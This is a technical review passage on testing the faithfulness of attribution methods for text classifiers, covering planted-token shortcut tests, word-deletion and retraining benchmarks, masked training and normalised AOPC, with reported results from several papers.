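*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example of why these tests are needed. It applies four common attribution methods to the same prediction by a film-review classifier. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

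### Planting a rule

The test works as follows:

1. Choose a rule. In the simplest one, a made-up token #0 means that the label is 0, and #1 means that it is 1.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label by the rule, whatever the rest of the text says. The copies make the training set 20% larger. Build a separate test set in which every text follows the rule.
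3. Train one model on the mixed data and a control model on the original data.
4. Use accuracy to confirm that the first model learned the rule.
5. Run each attribution method on the first model's predictions for the planted test set.
6. Check whether the planted tokens get the highest scores.

Bastings and colleagues also tried two rules that need a pair of tokens. In the "token in context" rule, #0 and #1 decide the label only if a third special token also appears in the text. In the "ordered pair" rule, #0 and #1 are both present, and whichever comes first decides the label. For both rules, they inserted single tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

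These rules imitate a real problem. Classifiers trained on IMDB reviews have learned to rely mostly on ratings such as "3 out of 10" rather than the rest of the review. The "3" is useful only together with the words after it, and only in the right order.

### Two jobs for accuracy

On the planted test sets, the models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while the control models were 50% accurate, which is chance. The rest of the text couldn't have produced the higher accuracy, so the models trained on mixed data used the planted tokens.

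Without this check, a low score for #0 would be ambiguous. The attribution method might have missed the token, or the model might never have learned the rule, in which case the low score would be correct. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) discuss this as the "blame problem" in *XAI-Units*. For tests on tabular data, they avoid it by building small networks by hand, so the mechanism is known from the start.

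A classifier can learn the planted rule with almost no change in its accuracy on ordinary texts. BERT, a transformer with about 110 million parameters, labelled 93.1% of ordinary film-review sentences correctly when trained on the original data. Training on planted data lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, and by only 0.2 on the other two datasets. A developer with only a standard test set would have little reason to suspect that these models had learned to base labels on a meaningless token.

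Because the planted labels are random, the ordinary words already point to the planted label in about half of the texts. If a text contains both "wonderful" and a token that means "positive", a high score for "wonderful" isn't obviously a mistake. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with texts in which the rule always reversed the original label, and got very similar results.

A smaller gap remains for the token-in-context rule. A model that relied on #0 and ignored the third token would pass both accuracy checks, because neither the planted nor the ordinary test set contains #0 by itself. The single tokens scattered through the training data make such a model unlikely, but a test set with single tokens would have ruled it out.

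### Which methods found the planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues planted each rule in three English datasets: SST2, which has short sentences from film reviews; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times longer; and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% are toxic. They fine-tuned BERT on each and also trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

Their main measure is precision at $k$, the share of the $k$ highest-scored tokens that are planted, averaged over the test texts. Here $k$ is the number of planted tokens in the rule. They also report the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

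The gradient gives each token a list of slopes, so gradient methods also need a way to reduce that list to a single score. Two options are the mean of the slopes and their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For slopes of 3 and −3, the mean is 0 but the L2 norm is about 4.2, so the mean can give a low score to a token to which the model is very sensitive.

These are the precision scores on SST2:

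| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
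| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Even the weak methods did better than random scores, which had a precision of 0.10 or less. But on BERT, in 71% of texts, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, a standard configuration, missed the one token that decided the label. Replacing the zero baseline with the mask token helped a lot, but raising the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

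The L2 norm of the plain gradient did best on BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it because it can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. Its precision was at least 0.96 in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, and 0.87 in the other. On the LSTM, the same method typically found only one of the two tokens in a pair. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which let information pass around a layer as well as through it.

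Planted tokens were mostly harder to find in longer texts. For the token-in-context rule on IMDB, LIME's precision on BERT was still 0.77, but its mean rank was 97, compared with 2 for the gradient norm. LIME often ranked one planted token at the top and the other far down the list, where a reader of a heat map would be unlikely to notice it.

All of these figures come from a single training run per model. Attributions can vary a lot between seeds, so small differences in the table may not mean much, but seed variation is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.99 and 0.29.

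### Answer keys taken from the data

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, avoid retraining by joining ordinary sentences into a "mosaic". Half of the sentences belong to a target class and half to other classes, in random order. If the target is "positive", evidence for it should lie in the positive sentences and evidence against it in the others. The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that falls where it should:

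$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

$P$ is the amount of positive attribution and $N$ the amount of negative attribution, ignoring the minus sign, both divided by sentence length. Suppose the positive sentence in a two-sentence mosaic has $P = 0.30$ and $N = 0.05$, and the negative sentence has $P = 0.05$ and $N = 0.10$. The score is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Chance would give scores near 0.5.

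Scoring attributions against the dataset's labels assumes that the classifier agrees with those labels. If it classifies a sarcastic negative review as positive, a faithful attribution will show positive evidence in the review, and TextFocus will count that evidence as an error. Mariotti and colleagues therefore build mosaics only from sentences that the classifier labels correctly. When they used misclassified sentences instead, the scores were lower and more spread out. The restriction reduces this source of error, but it excludes wrong predictions, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought needed explaining as much as correct ones. It also doesn't remove mixed evidence, such as a complaint in a review that is positive overall.

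On three DistilBERT classifiers, integrated gradients averaged 0.92 for SST2, 0.83 for IMDB and 0.94 for tweets labelled with six emotions. LIME averaged 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85. The plain gradient, gradient times input and two other methods all scored close to 0.5.

This looks like the reverse of the planted-token result for BERT, but the two tests used different configurations. Mariotti and colleagues took the mean of the gradient, which had also failed in the planted-token test. For integrated gradients, their best baseline was the unknown-word token, which Bastings and colleagues had tried only on the LSTM. The L2 norm would also be at a disadvantage in TextFocus because it has no negative scores, so a word that counts strongly against the target class would look like misplaced evidence for it. TextFocus is also more lenient in one respect, since an attribution can get a perfect score for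 highlighting the wrong words if they are in the right sentence.

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) also use the data to determine which words attributions should highlight. They wrote each of 1,610 sentences in a male, a female and a non-binary version that differ only in gendered words such as "she" and "her", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. They fine-tuned different parts of the network while keeping accuracy equivalent. Attributions matched the gendered words better when the training included BERT's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

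This difference in attributions between equally accurate models may not be a difference in faithfulness. Wilming and colleagues state that they grade attributions by which words are associated with the label in the data. If BERT had learned to associate certain occupations with men before fine-tuning, and still used that association a little, an attribution that revealed this would score lower.

### Planted clues in larger models

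More recent tests use generative language models, though still small ones by 2026 standards. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticised earlier planted-word tests for covering only extreme cases. They planted the names of real actors in IMDB reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 on these reviews. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, so the model still had to classify the rest without them.

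Accuracy again showed that the model used the names, though this time the effect was partial. GPT-2 labelled 84% of positive reviews correctly with the original actor's name, but only 54% when the name of the "bad" actor replaced it. Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether attribution methods gave this name higher scores than a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did, which agrees with most of the BERT results. Their new method, which traces the output of individual attention heads back to tokens, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. They didn't test the gradient norm.

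In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They planted a decisive example in the prompt instead of a word in the training data. A prompt might show "aa" becoming "aaaa" and "hh" becoming "hhhh", which fits both doubling and adding two letters. A single example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is adding two letters. Ye and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, and checked whether the decisive example was among the two with the highest attribution scores.

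As in the BERT ranking, the gradient norm often beat integrated gradients. However, gradient methods tended to get worse as the models got larger, and on some tasks no method worked well.

Their results also show that a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the clue. In one task, the rule was either to copy the letter in a fixed position or to copy the odd one out, and the clue was the example that showed which rule applied. Without that example, the 2-billion-parameter model was right 98% of the time when the first rule applied and 0.5% of the time when the second did. The model preferred the first rule, so it didn't need the clue for half of the questions, even though its average of about 49% looks like guessing. Removing the examples one at a time and watching the output should have been the most reliable way to identify the decisive example, but it ranked that example in the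 top two only 58% of the time.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested question answering on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave a model a passage that contradicted what it had memorised, such as one placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. If the model answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage. The top five attribution scores from integrated gradients or attention removed only about 9% of the uncertainty over whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. Scores from masking tokens one at a time removed about 20%, but that method's results varied a lot between models and datasets. All methods did worse on longer passages.

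For the same models, integrated gradients and attention had scored well on deletion tests, which have no known correct answer. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, and it is a reason to be careful about relying on either kind of test alone.

In these studies, the gradient norm again outperformed integrated gradients in the one comparison on larger models, and LIME did so again on GPT-2. But the tests on models larger than GPT-2 use artificial puzzles and factual questions, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a large model that classifies reviews or comments.

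### From planted rules to ordinary language

Sarpong and Commey value planted words because, unlike human rationales, they provide a known answer about what the model relies on. However, the rules have to be simple enough for the experimenter to be sure of them. A token like #0 has one meaning and always decides the label, whereas the evidence in an ordinary review is spread over many words, which can interact as they do in "not bad".

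A method's success on one planted rule doesn't reliably predict its success on another. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single planted token in every IMDB review, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule. If a method's results don't carry over from a one-token rule to a two-token rule, they probably won't carry over from planted tokens to irony.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a method misses the only word that matters, there is little reason to trust it on the same model when the evidence is subtler. The method may still be useful on other models, as the LSTM results for gradient times input show.

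Bastings and colleagues intend their protocol mainly for debugging, when a developer suspects a specific problem, such as the classifier relying on numerical ratings. The developer can plant a similar rule, retrain the same kind of model, and see which attribution method finds the rule. This is a sensible way to choose a method for investigating that suspicion, but it offers little help with rules that nobody has thought to plant.

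## Tests that delete words and measure the damage

Deletion tests, which include comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC, need no planted rule, so they work on any classifier and on ordinary text. But removing words also makes a text look strange, and that may be what changes the classifier's output.

### Deletion curves

The full test produces a curve:

1. Run an attribution method on every test text and rank the words in each text by their scores.
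2. Remove the top 10% of words from each text, or replace them with the mask token, and run the classifier again.
3. Do the same for the top 20%, 30% and so on, up to 100%.
4. Plot the classifier's accuracy, or its average probability for the label it first predicted, against the share of words removed.
5. Draw a second curve for words removed at random.

The second curve is the random baseline, which comes from deleting words at random. Almost any classifier gets worse as words are deleted, so a falling curve alone is little evidence that an attribution is faithful. An attribution passes if its curve falls faster than the baseline.

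Accuracy and probability can give opposite results. Suppose a two-class classifier labels four texts correctly, and two attribution methods each choose one word to remove from every text. The first four columns show the probability of the correct label:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average fall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – | 100% |
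| Without method A's word | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 100% |
| Without method B's word | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 50% |

Method A looks better when measured by probability, and method B looks better when measured by accuracy. Accuracy changes only when a probability crosses 0.5, so it doesn't reflect the large drops in probability that method A caused in the first two texts.

Accuracy also depends on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of faithfulness tests. Suppose a classifier calls a sarcastic review positive because of the word "wonderful". A faithful attribution ranks "wonderful" first, and removing it may correct the mistake. Accuracy then rises, which counts against the attribution. Counting how often the predicted label flips avoids this problem, but it misses every change that leaves the label the same. *Faithfulness Evaluation for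 Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) counts flips for language models, removing 5% of the tokens at a time.

*DMDIntel* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for language models, reports both the fall in accuracy and the fall in confidence when words are deleted. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, deleting the narrow set of toxic keywords that integrated gradients picked out greatly reduced accuracy, but the method often overlooked less explicit words that also mattered.

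### Texts with holes

A classifier learns from complete texts, so a review with half its words missing is out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data. The classifier may respond to it erratically, and the prediction might collapse even if the missing words carried no evidence.

In the best-known demonstration, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached an accuracy of 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value cut its accuracy to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the first network couldn't use it.

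Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agreed that there was a problem but thought the usual argument for it was too weak. They pointed out that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output. Whether a model trained on such texts would have behaved differently is a question about another model.

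Their own argument is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every comparison uses the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in training. The training data didn't determine that output, so it depends largely on things like the random seed and the training settings. So do the importance scores and any faithfulness scores calculated this way.

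The size of the problem depends on how one removes a word. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models and ten models of its close relative RoBERTa on each of two tasks, classifying film-review sentences from SST-2 and judging in SNLI whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed the same random words in five ways, so any differences in the damage came from the method of removal. Replacing words with the mask token, or blocking the network's attention to them, did the least damage. With BERT on SST-2, setting the word vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did. Filling the gaps with words from a language model and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

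### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It removes the top-scored features from both the training and test sets, trains a new model from scratch on the altered training data, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on data with similar gaps, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each attribution method and each share of removed features.

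Retraining the model after deleting words works poorly when the text contains redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful attribution might rank "great" first. After "great" is deleted, the retrained model can learn to rely on "liked" instead. Accuracy then stays high, and the test scores the faithful attribution no better than a poor one.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) introduced a recursive version of remove and retrain for text. It masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, recomputes the attributions, masks another 10%, and so on. If the retrained model relies on "liked", a faithful attribution method should rank that word first, and the next round will mask it. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable features, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, unlike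 plain remove and retrain.

To summarise a curve in one number, they use the relative area between curves. Let $p(t)$ be the model's performance after masking a share $t$ of the tokens by attribution score, and $b(t)$ its performance after masking the same share at random. In continuous form, the measure is

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \left[b(t) - p(t)\right]dt}{\int_0^1 \left[b(t) - b(1)\right]dt}$$

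A score of 100% means performance immediately dropped to its level on fully masked text. Zero means the attribution did no better than random masking, and a negative score means it did worse.

Madsen and colleagues tested eight datasets with five seeds each, using RoBERTa and an LSTM with an attention layer. They did not score attention for RoBERTa, because there is no single agreed way to turn its many sets of attention weights into one score per token. These are some of their results, in per cent:

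| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
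| bAbI-3 (artificial stories) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was the most faithful for every model and dataset. On SNLI, integrated gradients was the best of the methods tested on RoBERTa but worse than random on the LSTM. With RoBERTa, it did better than the plain gradient on film reviews and worse on hospital records, though the uncertainty on hospital records was large. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so researchers have to measure it for each combination. They also noted that integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient and is rarely worth it.

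The film-review results are the reverse of those for planted tokens in BERT, where the gradient norm easily beat integrated gradients with the same zero baseline. The difference may be partly due to the model, since the film-review results came from RoBERTa. The kind of evidence may also matter, because a method could be good at finding one decisive token but poor at ranking twenty moderately useful ones.

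Retraining can also leak the correct label. Madsen and colleagues computed attributions for the correct label, since masking the words behind a wrong prediction would improve performance. But if the method masks "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports the label, and leaves it in positive ones, any review that still contains "bad" is positive, and the retrained model can learn this. For bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, performance rose slightly at 60% masking, which should be impossible if masking only removes information. According to Madsen and colleagues, leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

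### Which model does retraining test?

The main objection to retraining is that the new model isn't the one whose predictions need explaining. In the earlier example, a classifier uses "excellent" and ignores "superb". Retraining it without "excellent" produces a classifier that uses "superb" and is 100% accurate. That accuracy isn't evidence against the original attribution. The recursive version then masks "superb" and gives the method a good score, but half of that score comes from explaining the second classifier. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say that their test evaluates a model architecture, not a specific trained model. Given how much attributions can vary between seeds, this seriously limits the test's use for checking a deployed classifier.

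Hooker and colleagues argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable in most cases, but their own artificial example shows that a model can also use features whose removal doesn't lower accuracy after retraining. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held up until those 12 features were gone, which they took as proof that retraining gives the right answer. However, all 16 features shared a common source of noise. A linear model can use a feature that contains only noise to subtract that noise from the others, and the least-squares model in this example generally would. Retraining correctly showed that the task didn't require those 12 features, but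 the original model still relied on them.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring an image's attribution map with a standard filter can improve its score, even though the filter uses neither the image nor the network and so can't add information about how the network works. Gaussian blurring led to lower accuracy after retraining, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. The other filter they tried did so in 74.

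The shape of the gaps seems to explain this. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, then retrained the network. Its accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one solid rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in small gaps but not large ones. The same might happen in text if an attribution selects whole phrases for removal, but these experiments only cover images.

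### Training on masked texts

Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts from the start, so that the texts with deleted words used to test its attributions resemble its training data. The classifier then does not need retraining for each attribution method, and the tested model can be the one in use.

Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with most of its words removed at random, and kept the same label. Across six datasets, this lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.7 points on average. But it raised the models' accuracy by up to 22.9 points when words were missing, and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

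Faithfulness scores changed substantially. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME's average comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. On SNLI, LIME's score fell from 0.82 to 0.75 and the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.34 to 0.43, so the gap between the two methods shrank by a third.

Hase and colleagues also tried a search that tests up to 1,000 random subsets of words and keeps the best-scoring one. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. They say good scores are easier to get from an ordinary model because its confidence on damaged texts often goes to 0 or 1. They therefore warn against preferring ordinary models for seeming easier to explain.

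Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed a more flexible form of this training. They left half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of its tokens. On 16 classification datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way performed as well on intact texts as normally trained models did, and slightly better on some tasks. Training took about twice as many passes through the data, and on artificial bAbI tasks, up to three of five runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to converge.

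Two checks tested whether the models had become used to masked tokens. When every token was masked, normally trained models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the new models matched that baseline. A statistical test also compared the models' internal activations on masked test texts with those on validation texts. Masked texts consistently looked familiar only with the new training. This test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that there are none.

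The faithfulness test then masks 10% of the tokens, recomputes the attribution on the masked text, and masks another 10%. The recursive version of remove and retrain does the same, but this test uses one model throughout. On SST-2, the gradient norm scored 40.4% and integrated gradients 45.3%, compared with 26.1% and 32.9% under recursive retraining. Madsen and colleagues call this comparison imperfect because the models differ and retraining leaks labels. They also couldn't measure how much the new training improved the attributions, because the test isn't valid on a model without it.

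Methods that themselves mask words scored highest. Masking tokens one at a time and ranking them by the effect scored 171%, and searching for the most damaging order of masking scored 187%. Scores can exceed 100% because these methods distinguish words that support a label from words that count against it. Masking only the supporting words pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer, which lowers performance more than an empty text does. One-at-a-time masking scored 54.9% when it ignored that distinction, not far above integrated gradients. On the second bAbI task, when both methods made the distinction, they were nearly tied, with 136.0% for one-at-a-time masking and 136.3% for integrated gradients.

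These results partly reflect the choice of test. A method that searches for damaging masks should do well on a test of that damage, because it optimises the test score directly. This isn't a flaw if importance means damage from masking, but the results aren't independent evidence for that definition.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combined masked training with a limit on how much the test removes. They fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on inputs with up to a fixed share of elements removed at random. In the test, they removed a random selection of the top-scored elements and never exceeded that share, so the test inputs were never more damaged than those in training. To evaluate the test, they degraded an attribution method in steps with random changes, producing a series of attributions whose correct ranking they knew. On images, time series and text, their test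 recovered the ranking better than earlier tests. In some cases, the standard deletion test had rated completely random attributions above ones that matched the known answer.

### How often a test prefers a real attribution to a random one

Faithfulness tests can themselves be tested with degraded attributions. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) proposed a simpler check after finding that metrics disagreed even on single sentences. On "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranked last of four attribution methods by sufficiency but first by the share of words that must be deleted to flip the label.

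They call their measure diagnosticity. For a metric $F$ and two attributions $u$ and $v$ of the same prediction, it is

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

This is the probability that $F$ ranks $u$ above $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. Nobody knows which attributions are more faithful, so Chan and colleagues took $u$ from a real method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and gave the words in $v$ random scores. They tested 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (SST, IMDB and AG News) and two models (BERT and a convolutional network).

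| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does probability rise as more important words return?) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between scores and effects of removal | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words deleted before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

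The last metric does so badly because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so the real and random attributions usually tie, and a tie doesn't count as a preference. Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five runs of the model per text. Monotonicity needs one run per token, an average of 193 per text for IMDB.

Diagnosticity depends on the assumption that real attribution methods beat random scores. In tests using recursive retraining, they did not for several combinations of model and task. In those cases, a metric that correctly prefers the random attribution gets a lower diagnosticity score. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) replaces the assumption with experiments on edited models and extends the measure to explanations written in ordinary language.

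### Removing words in proportion to their scores

Ordinary comprehensiveness treats all the words it removes alike. If two methods both choose "like" and "movie", they get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the weight to "like" and the other to "movie". Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead remove part of every word by randomly setting some of the numbers in each token's vector to zero.

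For soft comprehensiveness, the chance of deleting each number equals the token's attribution score. A token with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its vector, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. For soft sufficiency, the score is the chance of keeping each number. If $x'$ is the altered text and $x_0$ a text with every vector set to zero, soft comprehensiveness is

$$\frac{\max\left(0,\ m(x)_j - m(x')_j\right)}{m(x)_j - m(x_0)_j}$$

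when the denominator is positive. It is the fall in probability as a share of the fall from erasing everything. Soft sufficiency is 1 minus the same fraction, with $x'$ altered in the opposite way, so higher is better for both.

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and ordinary versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency on SST, AG News, medical abstracts and reading comprehension. They used BERT and two related models with five attribution methods. Switching to the soft versions raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. On AG News, it raised diagnosticity for comprehensiveness from 0.416 to 0.649 but lowered it for sufficiency from 0.385 to 0.294.

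The ordinary versions scored below 0.5 here, which is odd because they scored about 0.75 in Chan and colleagues' study. Zhao and Aletras used a different mix of attribution methods, without LIME, and longer texts in two of the four tasks. Their formulas also set negative falls to zero, which can create ties. Even the better soft metric gave the real attribution the better score only slightly more than half of the time, so it is hard to know whether the tests or the attributions were at fault.

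The soft test doesn't fully avoid unfamiliar inputs either. A token with a score near 1 gets a vector of almost all zeros, and zero vectors were among the more disruptive replacements in Hase and colleagues' experiments. The results also depend on how one scales the attribution scores, not only on their order.

### Deleting words or replacing them

Retraining and masked training both change the model, but some recent work leaves it unchanged. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) tries to cancel the distortion that missing features cause by fitting a simple linear correction to the model's output scores. The correction was enough in the paper's experiments, though it may not be for every type of model.

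*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) edits the text in two ways and checks whether the results agree. Both edits keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores. One deletes the remaining tokens, and the other replaces them with words from other texts, excluding words that strongly indicate a label. The paper compares each result with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is how often the attribution's selection preserves the prediction better than a random one, so 50% is chance.

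In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference between those two probabilities. Filling the gaps with other words gives 0.61, which preserves 39%. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%, although the model and the attribution do not change.

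Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using attention and gradients as attributions on four English tasks. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, attribution method and task had a win rate below 50%. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the text. They also found almost no correlation between win rates and overlap with human rationales on the one task where they checked, which supports treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties.

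In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention, changing the type of edit moved the win rate across the 55% threshold used for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On the much longer IMDB reviews, the same model's win rate was lower with deletion (71.3%) than with replacement (91.8%), perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a very unnatural text.

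For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the two win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty treat this kind of agreement as strong evidence of faithfulness, and a gap as a measure of how uncertain the result is. Agreement between two tests is better evidence than a single test, but both edits produce texts nobody would write, and replacement words can introduce new evidence.

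## How faithfulness scores mislead when models are compared

Researchers designed deletion tests to compare attribution methods on one classifier, but also use them to compare classifiers. A paper might report that a new training method left accuracy unchanged and raised comprehensiveness from 0.4 to 0.5, and conclude that the new model's attributions are more faithful. This conclusion is often unjustified, because the score also depends on how many words the model uses, how it combines them and how confident it is.

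### Exact attributions with different scores

Edin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two linear models. Each has four inputs, which we can think of as words, with a value of 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

If all four words are present, both models output 1. Each word contributes exactly its weight, so the weights are perfectly faithful attributions. Yet the two models get different AOPC scores:

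| Model and order of deletion | Total fall after each deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, highest first (comprehensiveness) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, highest first (comprehensiveness) | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| $f_1$, lowest first (sufficiency) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$, lowest first (sufficiency) | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

$f_2$ looks better on both measures, although neither attribution contains any error. It scores better only because 70% of its weight is on a single word. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few words may be desirable but think researchers should measure it separately, for example by the entropy of the attribution scores, which is higher when the scores are more evenly spread.

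The way a model combines words also affects the score. Edin and colleagues compare an OR model with an AND model. Both group the four words into two pairs, worth 0.7 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.3 for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The OR model adds a pair's value to its output if at least one of the two words is present, as with "great" and "wonderful" in a review. The AND model adds the value only if both words are present, as in "not bad". Neither model has simple weights for ranking the words, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of deletion. For the OR model, the highest possible average comes from deleting $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. The total falls after each deletion are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.6. For the AND model, the highest average comes from deleting $x_1$ and then $x_3$, which breaks both pairs as soon as possible. The total falls are then 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.925.

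The lowest possible average comprehensiveness is 0.325 for the OR model and 0.65 for the AND model. Even the worst attribution for the AND model scores higher than the best attribution for the OR model. Anyone comparing raw comprehensiveness would therefore always prefer the AND model, whichever attribution method they used, while anyone comparing raw sufficiency would always prefer the OR model.

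### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to rescale each score between the lowest value $L$ and the highest value $U$ that any order of deletion could produce for that model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - L}{U - L}$$

(This is the calculation in the paper's algorithm. The equation in its main text subtracts $U$ in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative and is probably a misprint.)

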